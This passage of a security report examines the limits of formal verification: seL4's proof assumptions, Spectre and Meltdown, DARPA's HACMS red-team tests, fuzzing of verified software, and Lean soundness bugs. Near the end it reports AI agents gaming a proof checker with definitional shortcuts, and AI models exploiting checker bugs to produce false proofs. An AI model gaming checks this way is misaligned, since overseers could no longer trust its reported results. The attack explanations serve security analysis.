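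This theorem required changes to the specification, which originally let the scheduler pick any ready thread. A scheduler that based its choices on a secret would have met that specification and leaked the secret. The team had to remove this freedom, and the guarantee now holds only between groups of programs that run on a fixed schedule.

Both theorems also depend on the system's configuration. If an engineer gives the music player a capability to write to the brake controller's memory, seL4 will allow the writes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a partial remedy in which engineers specify how capabilities should be distributed, and a verified start-up program distributes them exactly that way.

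Other mistakes are subtler. According to the seL4 Foundation's older list, *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation*, deleting a program's page tables does not cancel every capability tied to them. If a new program receives the same identifier, someone holding an old capability may be able to remove a page from the new program's memory. This behavior follows the kernel's specification, but an engineer could easily expect something else.

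### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, publishes its assumptions in advance. The main ones in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

- The hardware works as its model predicts. Attackers can sometimes violate this with software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to write.
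- The assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on Arm processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The boot code leaves the kernel in a proper starting state.
- Operations that manage the cache, and a similar store for address lookups, have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. This is true only if the kernel uses them correctly.
- The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The team proved many conditions for this but argued informally that they were sufficient, and it admits that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".
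- Devices do not write where they shouldn't. A network card can write to memory directly, without going through the MMU, so a music player that controlled one could order it to overwrite the brake controller.
- The confidentiality proof's hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The foundation comments: "We know this not to be the case."

Users must also trust the proof checker, but Klein and colleagues estimate that someone could write an independent replacement in a few hundred lines.

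Some of these assumptions have been removed or weakened since 2009. Versions with a binary proof no longer depend on the compiler being correct, and the verified start-up program reduces the risk of a wrong configuration. The team once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code, but the current version remains unproved. Many chips have an IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can reach. Engineers can use it today, but no verified version includes it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, and Heiser's group is still working on a suitable model.

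Each proof applies to particular versions of the kernel, and usually to a particular circuit board. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's list of completed proofs with its earlier announcements about RISC-V (an open processor design). It also includes two proofs announced in the foundation's *seL4 News* in 2026: confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, and correctness of the real-time version on RISC-V. A dash means the foundation lists no completed proof.

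| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD (x86-64) | yes | – | – | – |
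| Any version that uses several processor cores | – | – | – | – |

The last row matters most in practice, because almost every phone, laptop and server has several cores. A buyer who wants the proofs to apply has to run seL4 on one core.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that read secrets across the boundaries kernels are supposed to enforce. Both work because processors save time by starting instructions before checking whether they should run.

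Meltdown lets a program read the kernel's memory. On the affected chips, mostly Intel's, when a program tries to read a forbidden byte b, the processor fetches it and passes it to the next instruction before blocking the access. The attacker makes that next instruction read entry b of an array with 256 widely spaced entries, which brings the entry into the cache. The processor then blocks the access and discards the results, but entry b stays in the cache. As in the cache attacks on AES, the attacker then times a read of each entry, and the fastest read reveals b.

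Spectre makes a correct program leak its own data. For example, a program might read entry i of a table only if i is smaller than the table's length. An attacker calls this code many times with valid values, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a value that is too large. Before the check fails, the processor reads past the end of the table and uses what it finds, which leaves a trace in the cache. A proof that every table access stays within bounds doesn't prevent this, because the stray read never becomes part of the program's official result.

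The hardware model behind seL4's proofs leaves out the contents of the cache and the time an instruction takes. The theorem can therefore treat two states as identical to the music player (s ~ t) even though a program with a clock could tell them apart. The confidentiality theorem is still true after Spectre, but it covers less than a user might want. Spectre affects the Arm Cortex-A9, the processor on the board for which seL4 has its fullest set of proofs. Meltdown mostly affected Intel chips, for which seL4 had no confidentiality proof. The developers later added an option that hides most of the kernel's memory while other programs run.

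By this report's standard, both attacks are bypasses, and the team had described the gap in advance. Klein and colleagues warned in 2010 that their model might not be precise enough to deal with covert channels. Toby Murray and colleagues explicitly excluded timing channels from their 2013 confidentiality proof. Before 2018, most people thought of timing channels as a slow way to extract a cryptographic key or smuggle out a few bits, but Meltdown could copy a kernel's entire memory.

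Spectre and Meltdown did not affect integrity, because they only let an attacker read data. An attacker can't use them directly to disable the brakes, but may be able to steal a password with them and use it to gain write access.

### Time protection

In 2019 Qian Ge, Heiser and colleagues proposed a defence that they called time protection. An ordinary kernel stops programs from interfering with one another's memory, and theirs also stops them from affecting one another's speed. The design has four main parts:

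1. The system divides the large shared cache between groups of programs. The address of a block of memory determines where in the cache it can go, so the system can give each group blocks that never compete for the same space.
2. Some parts of the processor are too small to divide, such as the innermost caches and the branch predictor, which guesses how checks will turn out. The kernel clears these whenever it switches from one group to another.
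3. Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program wrote a lot of data, which would itself leak information. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next group.
4. Each group gets its own copy of the kernel's code, because a shared copy would leave traces in the cache.

The second part needs support from the processor. In a 2021 paper from Heiser's research group, Trustworthy Systems, and ETH Zurich, Nils Wistoff and colleagues found that software could not completely clear a simple RISC-V processor. Adding one instruction to the chip closed all five timing channels they measured. Most commercial processors have no instruction that clears them this thoroughly, so a software update cannot give existing machines full time protection.

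Proving that time protection works is harder than building it, because the hardware model has to include the parts of the processor that cause delays. In 2023 Rob Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked proof for a generic model of an operating system. Work to apply it to seL4's C code is still ongoing, according to Sison's talk in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). His team changed its approach because its earlier additions kept breaking the existing correctness proofs.

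Groups of programs often need to communicate. According to the same talk, even a one-way message can leak information back to its sender if the sender can measure how quickly the receiver handles it. The team has built ways of sending messages that should prevent this, but hasn't yet proved that they do. So as of 2026, seL4's proofs don't rule out timing leaks on any processor.

### Flaws that users have found

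The seL4 Foundation claims in *seL4 Proofs* that no one has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. The foundation is an interested party, but its code is public and it openly reports its own failures. The table lists the security flaws described in the foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

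| Fixed in | Flaw | Result | Verified versions affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Null-pointer error on multicore Arm with virtual machines | Kernel crash | No |
| November 2025 | Faulty records of virtual processors on x86 | Kernel crash | No |
| July 2026 | Jump to an address chosen by the attacker on x86-64 with virtual machines | Attacker's code runs in the kernel | No |
| July 2026 | Cache operation on unmapped memory on 32-bit Arm | Kernel crash | Yes |
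| July 2026 | One processor register mishandled when Arm switches between virtual machines | One program can overwrite a value that another is about to read | Yes |

The first three are good evidence that the proof prevents bugs. The same project maintains the verified and unverified versions, in the same style and with the same tests. The proof rules out errors like the null-pointer one, which appeared only in unverified code. The comparison isn't perfect, since virtual machines and multiple cores are difficult to program for, and one would expect more bugs there anyway.

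The cache flaw is more awkward for seL4. A program could map a block of memory and then remove the page table that the mapping relied on, which left the program with a stale capability that still referred to the lost mapping. If the program then asked the kernel to run a cache operation on that memory, the kernel tried to use the missing mapping and crashed. The flaw was in every earlier version, including verified ones, and the foundation rated it critical.

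The kernel should have checked that the mapping still existed. The proof could not reveal the missing check because it falsely assumed that cache operations never affect the kernel. Klein and colleagues had warned in 2010 that this assumption holds only if cache operations "are used correctly", so someone looking for a weakness knew where to start, but nobody reported this one until 2026. The two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 limit the damage because they don't give programs the capabilities that the attack requires.

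### AI bug-finders and seL4

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that improved the attack on seven-round AES, has also found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. They include a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its careful attention to security.

Some evidence suggests that similar tools have been used on seL4. Later in 2026 the foundation released version 17.0.0, after an audit of unverified versions and of the unproved code in verified ones. In *seL4 News* it thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems, but it does not name a model or explain how Anthropic found them. An AI model may have found them, but nobody has confirmed this.

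There appears to be no published account of an AI model attacking seL4's verified code. Such a test would be worth running, even though a correct proof implies it should find nothing. It could still reveal a behaviour that the specification allows but no user would want, or another hardware assumption that the kernel violates.

### Has seL4's guarantee held?

Nobody has reported an attack on seL4 within its stated threat model since the proofs were completed. Users have had access to the code and proofs since July 2014, and outsiders have attacked drones and a helicopter that ran on the kernel. Far fewer people have tried to break seL4 than AES, but that matters less because seL4 has a proof that anyone can recheck by machine.

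The assumptions behind seL4's proofs have held up less well than the proofs themselves. Timing channels defeat confidentiality in practice, and in July 2026 alone the project fixed two flaws in verified versions, both of which the proofs had missed because their assumptions excluded them. The integrity guarantee is strong on a single core if no untrusted program controls a device that can write to memory. An engineer who needs to keep secrets from a program on the same processor cannot rely on the proofs alone, and may do better to run that program on a separate machine.

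## The DARPA drone and helicopter tests

A proof about a kernel can't show that its assumptions hold in a working machine. One way to check is to build the machine and let skilled people attack it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

In the DARPA programme, a red team (skilled people hired to attack a system to test it) first attacked ordinary vehicles. Engineers then rebuilt the vehicles in three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked again after each one. The aircraft were a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot.

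In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe the threat model they used when they managed the programme. They assumed that an attacker knew everything about the design, including the source code, but couldn't touch the vehicle, and that the hardware worked correctly. They concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once.

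*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, explains two further assumptions the engineers made. An authorised operator may order the aircraft to do anything, even crash, so the design offers no protection against someone who steals an operator's identity. Software also cannot prevent an attacker from jamming the radio.

### The original aircraft

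The red team had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and source code. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone itself. It broke into the Little Bird helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in components from outside suppliers. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

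### How the engineers rebuilt them

The final version of each aircraft has two computers. The flight computer keeps it stable, and the mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The Little Bird's original mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux, with no internal barriers to keep an attacker who broke into one part out of the rest.

The redesign had four main elements:

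1. An architecture model lists every component and every permitted connection between them. Engineers used software to check the model, for example to confirm that every command passes through the decryption component before the aircraft acts on it.
2. The engineers wrote the critical components in Ivory, a memory-safe language. Ivory has no null pointers and no pointer arithmetic, and every array has a fixed length, so a programmer can't write the usual kinds of memory error.
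3. On the mission computer, seL4 enforces the architecture. If the model contains no connection between two components, seL4 should prevent them from exchanging data.
4. A tool called Trusted Build generates the system's configuration and connecting code from the model, so that the aircraft runs the design the engineers analysed.

The quadcopter's camera software ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. The engineers assumed that an attacker would take over the virtual machine. According to *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the technical report by the lead contractor, Rockwell Collins, and its partners, the virtual machine could send the rest of the system only the positions of boxes drawn around objects in the picture. This is a narrow interface, meaning that it allows so few kinds of input and output that engineers can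 analyse all of them.

The Little Bird kept more of its old code. The camera controls and data logger each ran in a separate Linux partition. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system because seL4 did not support its processor, and the innermost control loop remained in the original C.

### What the red team achieved

| Stage | What the red team could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Documents, source code, six weeks | Took over both aircraft |
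| After phase 1 | The same, against the rebuilt quadcopter by radio | No break-in |
| After phase 2 | The same, plus full control of a Linux partition | Destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the partition |
| After phase 3 | Attacks by radio and from non-critical components on board | No exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts |

The phase 1 quadcopter did not yet run seL4. Its engineers had proved that its software was memory-safe and discarded any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, so a remote attacker had very few ways to compromise it.

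The phase 2 test was much harder for the defenders. The red team had root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any program there, as if it had already broken in. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight. The camera software failed completely, but the drone kept flying normally.

### The attacks in flight

The team demonstrated its final quadcopter in Virginia in April 2017. Attackers first targeted an unverified version with a known flaw. They entered the camera's virtual machine over Wi-Fi, reached memory outside it and replaced the drone's encryption keys with their own. Then they landed the drone in "hostile territory". When they tried the same attack on the verified version, they could see only blank memory. They then ran a program that endlessly copies itself, which crashed the camera software. The operator still had control of the drone and restarted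 the camera by radio within seconds.

The Little Bird test took place on 9 February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. The red team had built a tiny computer that acted as a keyboard when plugged into the data logger's USB port and typed commands that made the camera fold away. This worked on the original software, but on the rebuilt helicopter the malware couldn't get out of the data logger's partition.

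The second attack was harder to contain. The Little Bird has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is pointed at, and Boeing altered the camera software to report a false point outside the permitted area. Isolation doesn't prevent this attack, because the helicopter is supposed to follow the camera in this mode. Instead, a separate geofence component compared the helicopter's position and speed with a permitted rectangle and made the helicopter loiter before it could cross the boundary. An attacker could presumably still have used a false point to steer the helicopter within the rectangle.

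DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, says the agency risked the lives of two test pilots while the red team tried to hack the helicopter. The technical report describes a more controlled test, with two attacks prepared in advance, one of them by Boeing, and a safety pilot who could override the computer. The flight showed that the defences worked against those attacks on a real aircraft, but the six-week tests are better evidence because the red team could choose its own methods.

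### The DEF CON trial

On 6 August 2021 DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that visitors could do whatever they wanted to the camera software. Nobody took over the drone, according to Raymond Richards, DARPA's programme manager. The organisers had disabled flight for safety.

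Gernot Heiser (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively", but neither he nor Richards said how many people tried or how many hours they spent. The trial adds little to the earlier results, because conventions last only a few days and the professionals had already failed with six weeks and a better starting position.

### How much the tests prove

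The comparison with the original aircraft is the strongest evidence. The red team took over both originals, so its later failures were not due to a lack of skill. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also knew the rebuilt systems unusually well because its members had attended design meetings. The redesign clearly made these aircraft much harder to hack.

The tests are much weaker evidence that no serious flaw remained. Suppose a team of this quality has a probability p of breaking in during one assessment, and that the three assessments were independent. The probability of three failures in a row is

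(1 − p)³

If each assessment independently had a 63% chance of success, the chance of three failures in a row would be about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures therefore rule out only success rates above 63%. DARPA would have needed 59 failed assessments in a row to rule out success rates above 5%.

The quadcopter's kernel presumably contained the cache flaw that the seL4 Foundation fixed in July 2026, and the red team probably missed it. The attackers may have been unable to trigger it, because the engineers used a standard framework that protects against it. Still, the attackers had the source code, and nobody reported the flaw for another nine years.

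The red team's incentives are hard to judge. DARPA paid both the attackers and the defenders. Cofer and colleagues call the red team "friendly adversaries", whose job was to report problems so that the engineers could fix them in the next version. That is a good way to improve a system, but it differs from trying to embarrass its designers. Neither Cofer and colleagues nor DARPA says how large the team was or whether its members earned anything extra for a successful attack.

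Almost all public information about the tests comes from DARPA, its contractors and the creators of seL4. The red team's final report, as quoted by Cofer and colleagues, is more cautious than some of the publicity. The red team described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack" and reported no memory corruption or isolation failures in the formally verified components, a finding that does not cover the unverified ones.

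Some claims overstated what had been proved. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, quotes Darren Cofer as saying that the team had proofs that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. The seL4 team acknowledges in its article that nobody had an overall proof of system security.

DARPA writes that the hackers on the Little Bird helicopter were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. But its mission computer had an Intel processor, and as of 2018 the seL4 team listed current proofs only for 32-bit Arm. The quadcopter did use an Arm chip, but the version of seL4 that supports virtual machines had no integrity proof. So on both aircraft, confidence that the partitions would hold depended partly on testing and on the kernel's similarity to a more fully verified version.

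Combining tools that were each safe on their own could also introduce errors. Rockwell Collins reports that during the work on the Little Bird, the Ivory compiler produced code that treated a piece of memory as 300 bytes long, while another code generator had reserved only 67 bytes for it. The program wrote zeros past the end of the reserved memory and crashed. Ivory is designed to prevent this kind of error, called a buffer overflow, but neither tool checked what size the other used.

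The rules also excluded attacks that a real enemy would try, such as jamming a drone or tampering with the hardware of a captured one. The tests did not cover Rowhammer either. The engineers stated these exclusions and specified what the aircraft should do if it lost its radio link. An attack excluded by the rules would be a bypass, but the owner could still lose the aircraft.

### A bug bounty with different results

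In 2020 DARPA ran a much larger test of a different technology. Its Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) bug bounty paid outside researchers to find flaws in experimental processors whose hardware was designed to block common software attacks. The processors ran on programmable chips in Amazon's cloud, so researchers could attack them from anywhere. Some ran deliberately vulnerable applications to test whether the hardware would prevent exploits.

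DARPA announced the results in January 2021. More than 580 researchers had spent over 13,000 hours on the processors between July and October and had found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three of high severity. Like the buffer overflow on the Little Bird, most of the critical ones came from interactions between separately designed parts, in this case the new hardware, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) and the operating system.

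The researchers needed about 1,300 hours for each valid vulnerability. A red team of five people working full time for six weeks would put in 1,200 hours. If flaws in the rebuilt aircraft had been as common and as easy to find as those in the processors, a team that size would have found about one per assessment. One assessment with no findings would then not have been surprising, but three in a row would have been fairly unlikely.

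The two programmes differ too much for a direct comparison. The FETT processors were prototypes without a complete proof like seL4's, and their designers were trying to protect programs that contained known flaws. The HACMS engineers had an easier task, because they could rewrite the critical software and leave everything else in a partition they were prepared to let attackers take over. But the HACMS results would have been more convincing if the programme had, like FETT, used hundreds of independent attackers and paid them for every flaw they found.

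## Bugs found in verified compilers and servers

A red team can make only a few serious attempts on a system in six weeks, but a computer can fuzz a program by trying millions of inputs overnight. Fuzzing imitates a skilled attacker poorly, because it mostly finds accidental errors and doesn't combine them into a plan. But when researchers fuzz verified software, they can check whether each error is in the part that the proof covers.

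### Random programs as tests

A compiler error can make a correct program behave incorrectly. CompCert compiles a large part of the C language and has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave like the source program. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives its size as 42,000 lines, including about 6,000 for the compiler and 32,000 for the proof.

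*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, which the researchers used to test CompCert and ten other compilers. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the output. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If one compiler's checksum differs from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. This test would miss an error shared by all the compilers, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

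The comparison works only if each program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains one. Another 52 are unspecified, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Csmith avoids both by building each program in small steps:

1. It randomly picks something that C's grammar allows at that point, such as a loop or an assignment, and chooses variables for it.
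2. It works out which variables the new code could read or change, and where each pointer could point.
3. It discards the new code if it could make the program's meaning ambiguous.
4. For problems that it can't rule out in advance, such as overflow, it adds checks that run with the program.

Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. All eleven compilers they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that the program evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

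### The errors in CompCert

The first mistranslation the team found in CompCert involved this expression:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. CompCert's code returned 0, apparently because it treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which makes −1 equal to 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which prepares source code for the verified part and was itself unverified. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

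Two more bugs came from the specification of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the 16-bit field for that number can't hold anything below −32,768. The specification omitted this limit because CompCert's developers expected a later tool, the assembler, to reject such numbers. It did, so no faulty program resulted. The team also found a few crashes.

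Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where the compiler rewrites a program to make it faster, but found none in CompCert's middle stages, which are verified. By early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find a mistranslation, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years trying. Their comparison of 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, with a million random programs, took about 2.3 years of processor-core time, so CompCert probably received more than twice as much computing as all those versions together. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the result does not cover how CompCert handles them.

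### Three verified servers

A distributed system runs a service on several computers that keep copies of the same data, so the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

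| Location | Bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A missing requirement; a check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that joins the proved part to the operating system | 11 | Lost data after a crash; repeated network messages applied twice |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked for errors in the verified systems' protocols, but found none. They counted twelve protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They caution against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Among the verified systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its shim layer.

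### How one request became two

One of Verdi's bugs let a client slip extra commands into a request. Verdi sends requests as text, with spaces between the parts and a newline at the end. Suppose the server stores value1, value2 and value3 under key1, key2 and key3. An attacker asks for the value of a key with this peculiar name:

key1 - - [newline] 132201621 216857 GET key2

The software should have marked the newline as part of the name, but it sends the text unchanged. The server therefore sees two requests, one for key1 and one for key2, and answers both. The client expects one answer for each request, so it reads value1 and leaves value2 waiting. After that, every answer arrives one request late:

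| Next request | Answer the client reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| key1 | value2 | value1 |
| key2 | value1 | value2 |
| key3 | value2 | value3 |

If an application let strangers choose key names, they could use this bug to run their own commands. The verified part of Verdi did what its developers had proved, since it received two valid requests and carried out both. The proof assumed that each request came from a client that had meant to make it, so this is a bypass. Verdi could prevent it by sending the length of each name first, so that the server can find where the name ends.

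Another bug affected code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved part. A function listed the entries a server had missed while offline, calling itself once for each entry. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

### Wrong specifications and faulty tools

Clients resend a request if they get no reply, so a server has to recognise duplicates. Otherwise a single request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code recognised duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider this protection part of their guarantee. The two groups of experts had understood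 the same guarantee differently, and a customer could easily have done so too.

The worst tool error was in NuBuild, which ran IronFleet's verifier on each file and read its output. NuBuild stopped reading after the line that gave the number of errors in the program, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. NuBuild would then accept any program, even one that asserted something false.

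### Fuzzing verified code with AI

In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. The main theorem covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April test in which a researcher had a Claude agent attack a library verified in Lean. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran sixteen fuzzers for about 19 hours and 105.8 million executions. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but found one bug in unproved code and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

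The unproved code in lean-zip reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The runtime bug was more serious. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2^64. If a file asks for the largest possible n, the sum is

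24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23

The program then reads as much data as the file supplies into a 23-byte buffer and overwrites the memory beyond it. Lean's developers fixed this bug in April, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

The clean result for the proved code is less impressive than the number of executions suggests, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, with or without a proof. The agent gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. A search for crashes also does little to test whether the library decompresses files correctly. The theorem is weaker than it looks, since it would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged. However, lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format.

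*Keel* (2026) offers a better comparison because its developers gave the same inputs to a verified and an unverified program. Both check certificates, which are proofs that a small piece of code is safe to run inside the Linux kernel. None of about 64 million altered certificates made the verified checker crash, hang or leak memory. The same fuzzing campaign found five bugs in the unverified checker, two of which the developers had found in no other way. The developers were testing their own product, but the bugs in the unverified checker show that the fuzzer could find real errors.

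Fuzzers use a small program called a harness to pass inputs to a library, and the harness can also serve as the specification for a proof. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system that proves that no input smaller than 64 MB can make the harness crash or fail its checks. The proof covers inputs a fuzzer might never try, but not programs that call the library in other ways.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

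All of these proofs depend on a program that checks them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is false. Lean's proof-checking kernel and Nanoda, a separate checker written to catch errors in the kernel, both accepted it.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains the bug that the proof exploited. When an expression took a field out of a record, the kernel sometimes failed to check that the record had the right type. By passing off one type of data as another, Brossard could prove that 0 = 1. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an attacker could have "proved" that an insecure program was secure. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, submitted a fix the day the bug was identified, but warned that there would be more because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in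 the kernels".

According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), OpenAI soon reported three more soundness problems found by AI testing, and one of its agents used one of them to produce two different proofs of a false statement. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw the security company found while using GPT-5.6. Lean's compiled code did not match its logical definitions for one operation on text, which was enough to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The trick did not defeat the kernel's checks. It works only if a proof relies on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption when a user asks. Kumar's proof listed no extra assumptions.

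An author is unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because two expressions must be carefully engineered to coincide. The danger comes from someone who wants to pass off a false proof as valid, or from an AI model that developers reward whenever the checker accepts its work.

Such a model may not even need a bug in the checker. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because the AI agents had used a shortcut in a definition instead of proving the intended result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a failure in the tools around the kernel that is much the same as NuBuild's. In older versions of Lean, an error let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked.

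### Are proofs too brittle?

A proof can also be correct but of little use to the people who run the software. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, call proofs a brittle form of assurance because changing one line of code can invalidate much of the reasoning, and if a single assumption is false, nobody can reliably measure how much protection remains. Murray knew the problem firsthand from working on seL4's confidentiality proof.

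Engineers often have to change or restrict a system to satisfy a proof. The confidentiality theorem for seL4 assumes that interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, are switched off, so programs must check each device repeatedly instead. This restriction makes sense if an attacker could use interrupts to pass information. But an owner who trusts every program and only wants to keep the programs' memory separate must also accept it or do without the theorem.

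Researchers sometimes prove something about a system that nobody uses. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse its two phases separately. Their proof applies to the modified protocol, which takes longer to connect. Murray and van Oorschot say it was unclear to outsiders whether the extra message stopped a real attack or only made the proof easier.

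Proofs can also break during maintenance. Many verifiers use an automatic solver that can fail after a harmless change, such as renaming a variable. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services who found that this problem grew with their code until it delayed releases. He hopes that AI models, which are already good at writing proofs, will make repairing these proofs much easier.

The usual reply is that a proof shows defenders where to look. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification, said in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so attackers and auditors could concentrate on what was left. Cormac Herley and van Oorschot made a similar point in 2017. The bug hunts support this view, since the bugs in the three distributed systems clustered around the boundary of the proof, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines. A test kit aimed at those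 components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

In late 2012, Murray and his colleagues wrote that their confidentiality proof for the seL4 kernel could miss a leak through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found that seL4 failed to clear one such part when it switched between programs, so two programs that should have been isolated could signal to each other. The team then used further proofs to search a model of the processor for similar leaks.

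But this only helps people who can find and understand the assumptions, which takes work even for experts. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. Most buyers will not spend that long, and few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to check the assumptions for them.

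## Devices and programs with few inputs

The assumptions behind a security guarantee are easier to check if the system accepts few inputs. An attacker who can only press one button has few things to try, and an engineer may be able to consider them all. Some devices and programs rely on limited inputs for most of their security, with mixed results.

### Data diodes

A data diode lets data pass between two networks in one direction only. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has nothing that can send light back, so no software on either network can reverse the flow.

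| Protected network | What the diode blocks | What it does not block |
|---|---|---|
| Receives only, such as an archive of secret documents | Documents leaving through the link, even if malware is already inside | Malware that arrives in a permitted file and deletes or alters documents |
| Sends only, such as a power station that publishes its readings | Commands and malware from outside | Malware inside that sends out secrets along with the readings |

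The argument for the archive's secrecy is much like Shannon's for the one-time pad. The sending network's behavior depends only on its own data, so an attacker there learns nothing about the archive through the link, however clever they are. Establishing a similar property between two programs on the seL4 kernel takes a long proof, but an inspector can check a diode by confirming that it has no return path.

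Most internet transfers rely on the receiver to acknowledge what has arrived. A data diode blocks these acknowledgements, so the sender has to repeat data or add redundancy, and never learns whether a file got through. If an operator adds a return wire for acknowledgements, malware can leak secrets by delaying some of them. The diode also doesn't block other routes. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably spread on USB sticks to computers that had no internet connection.

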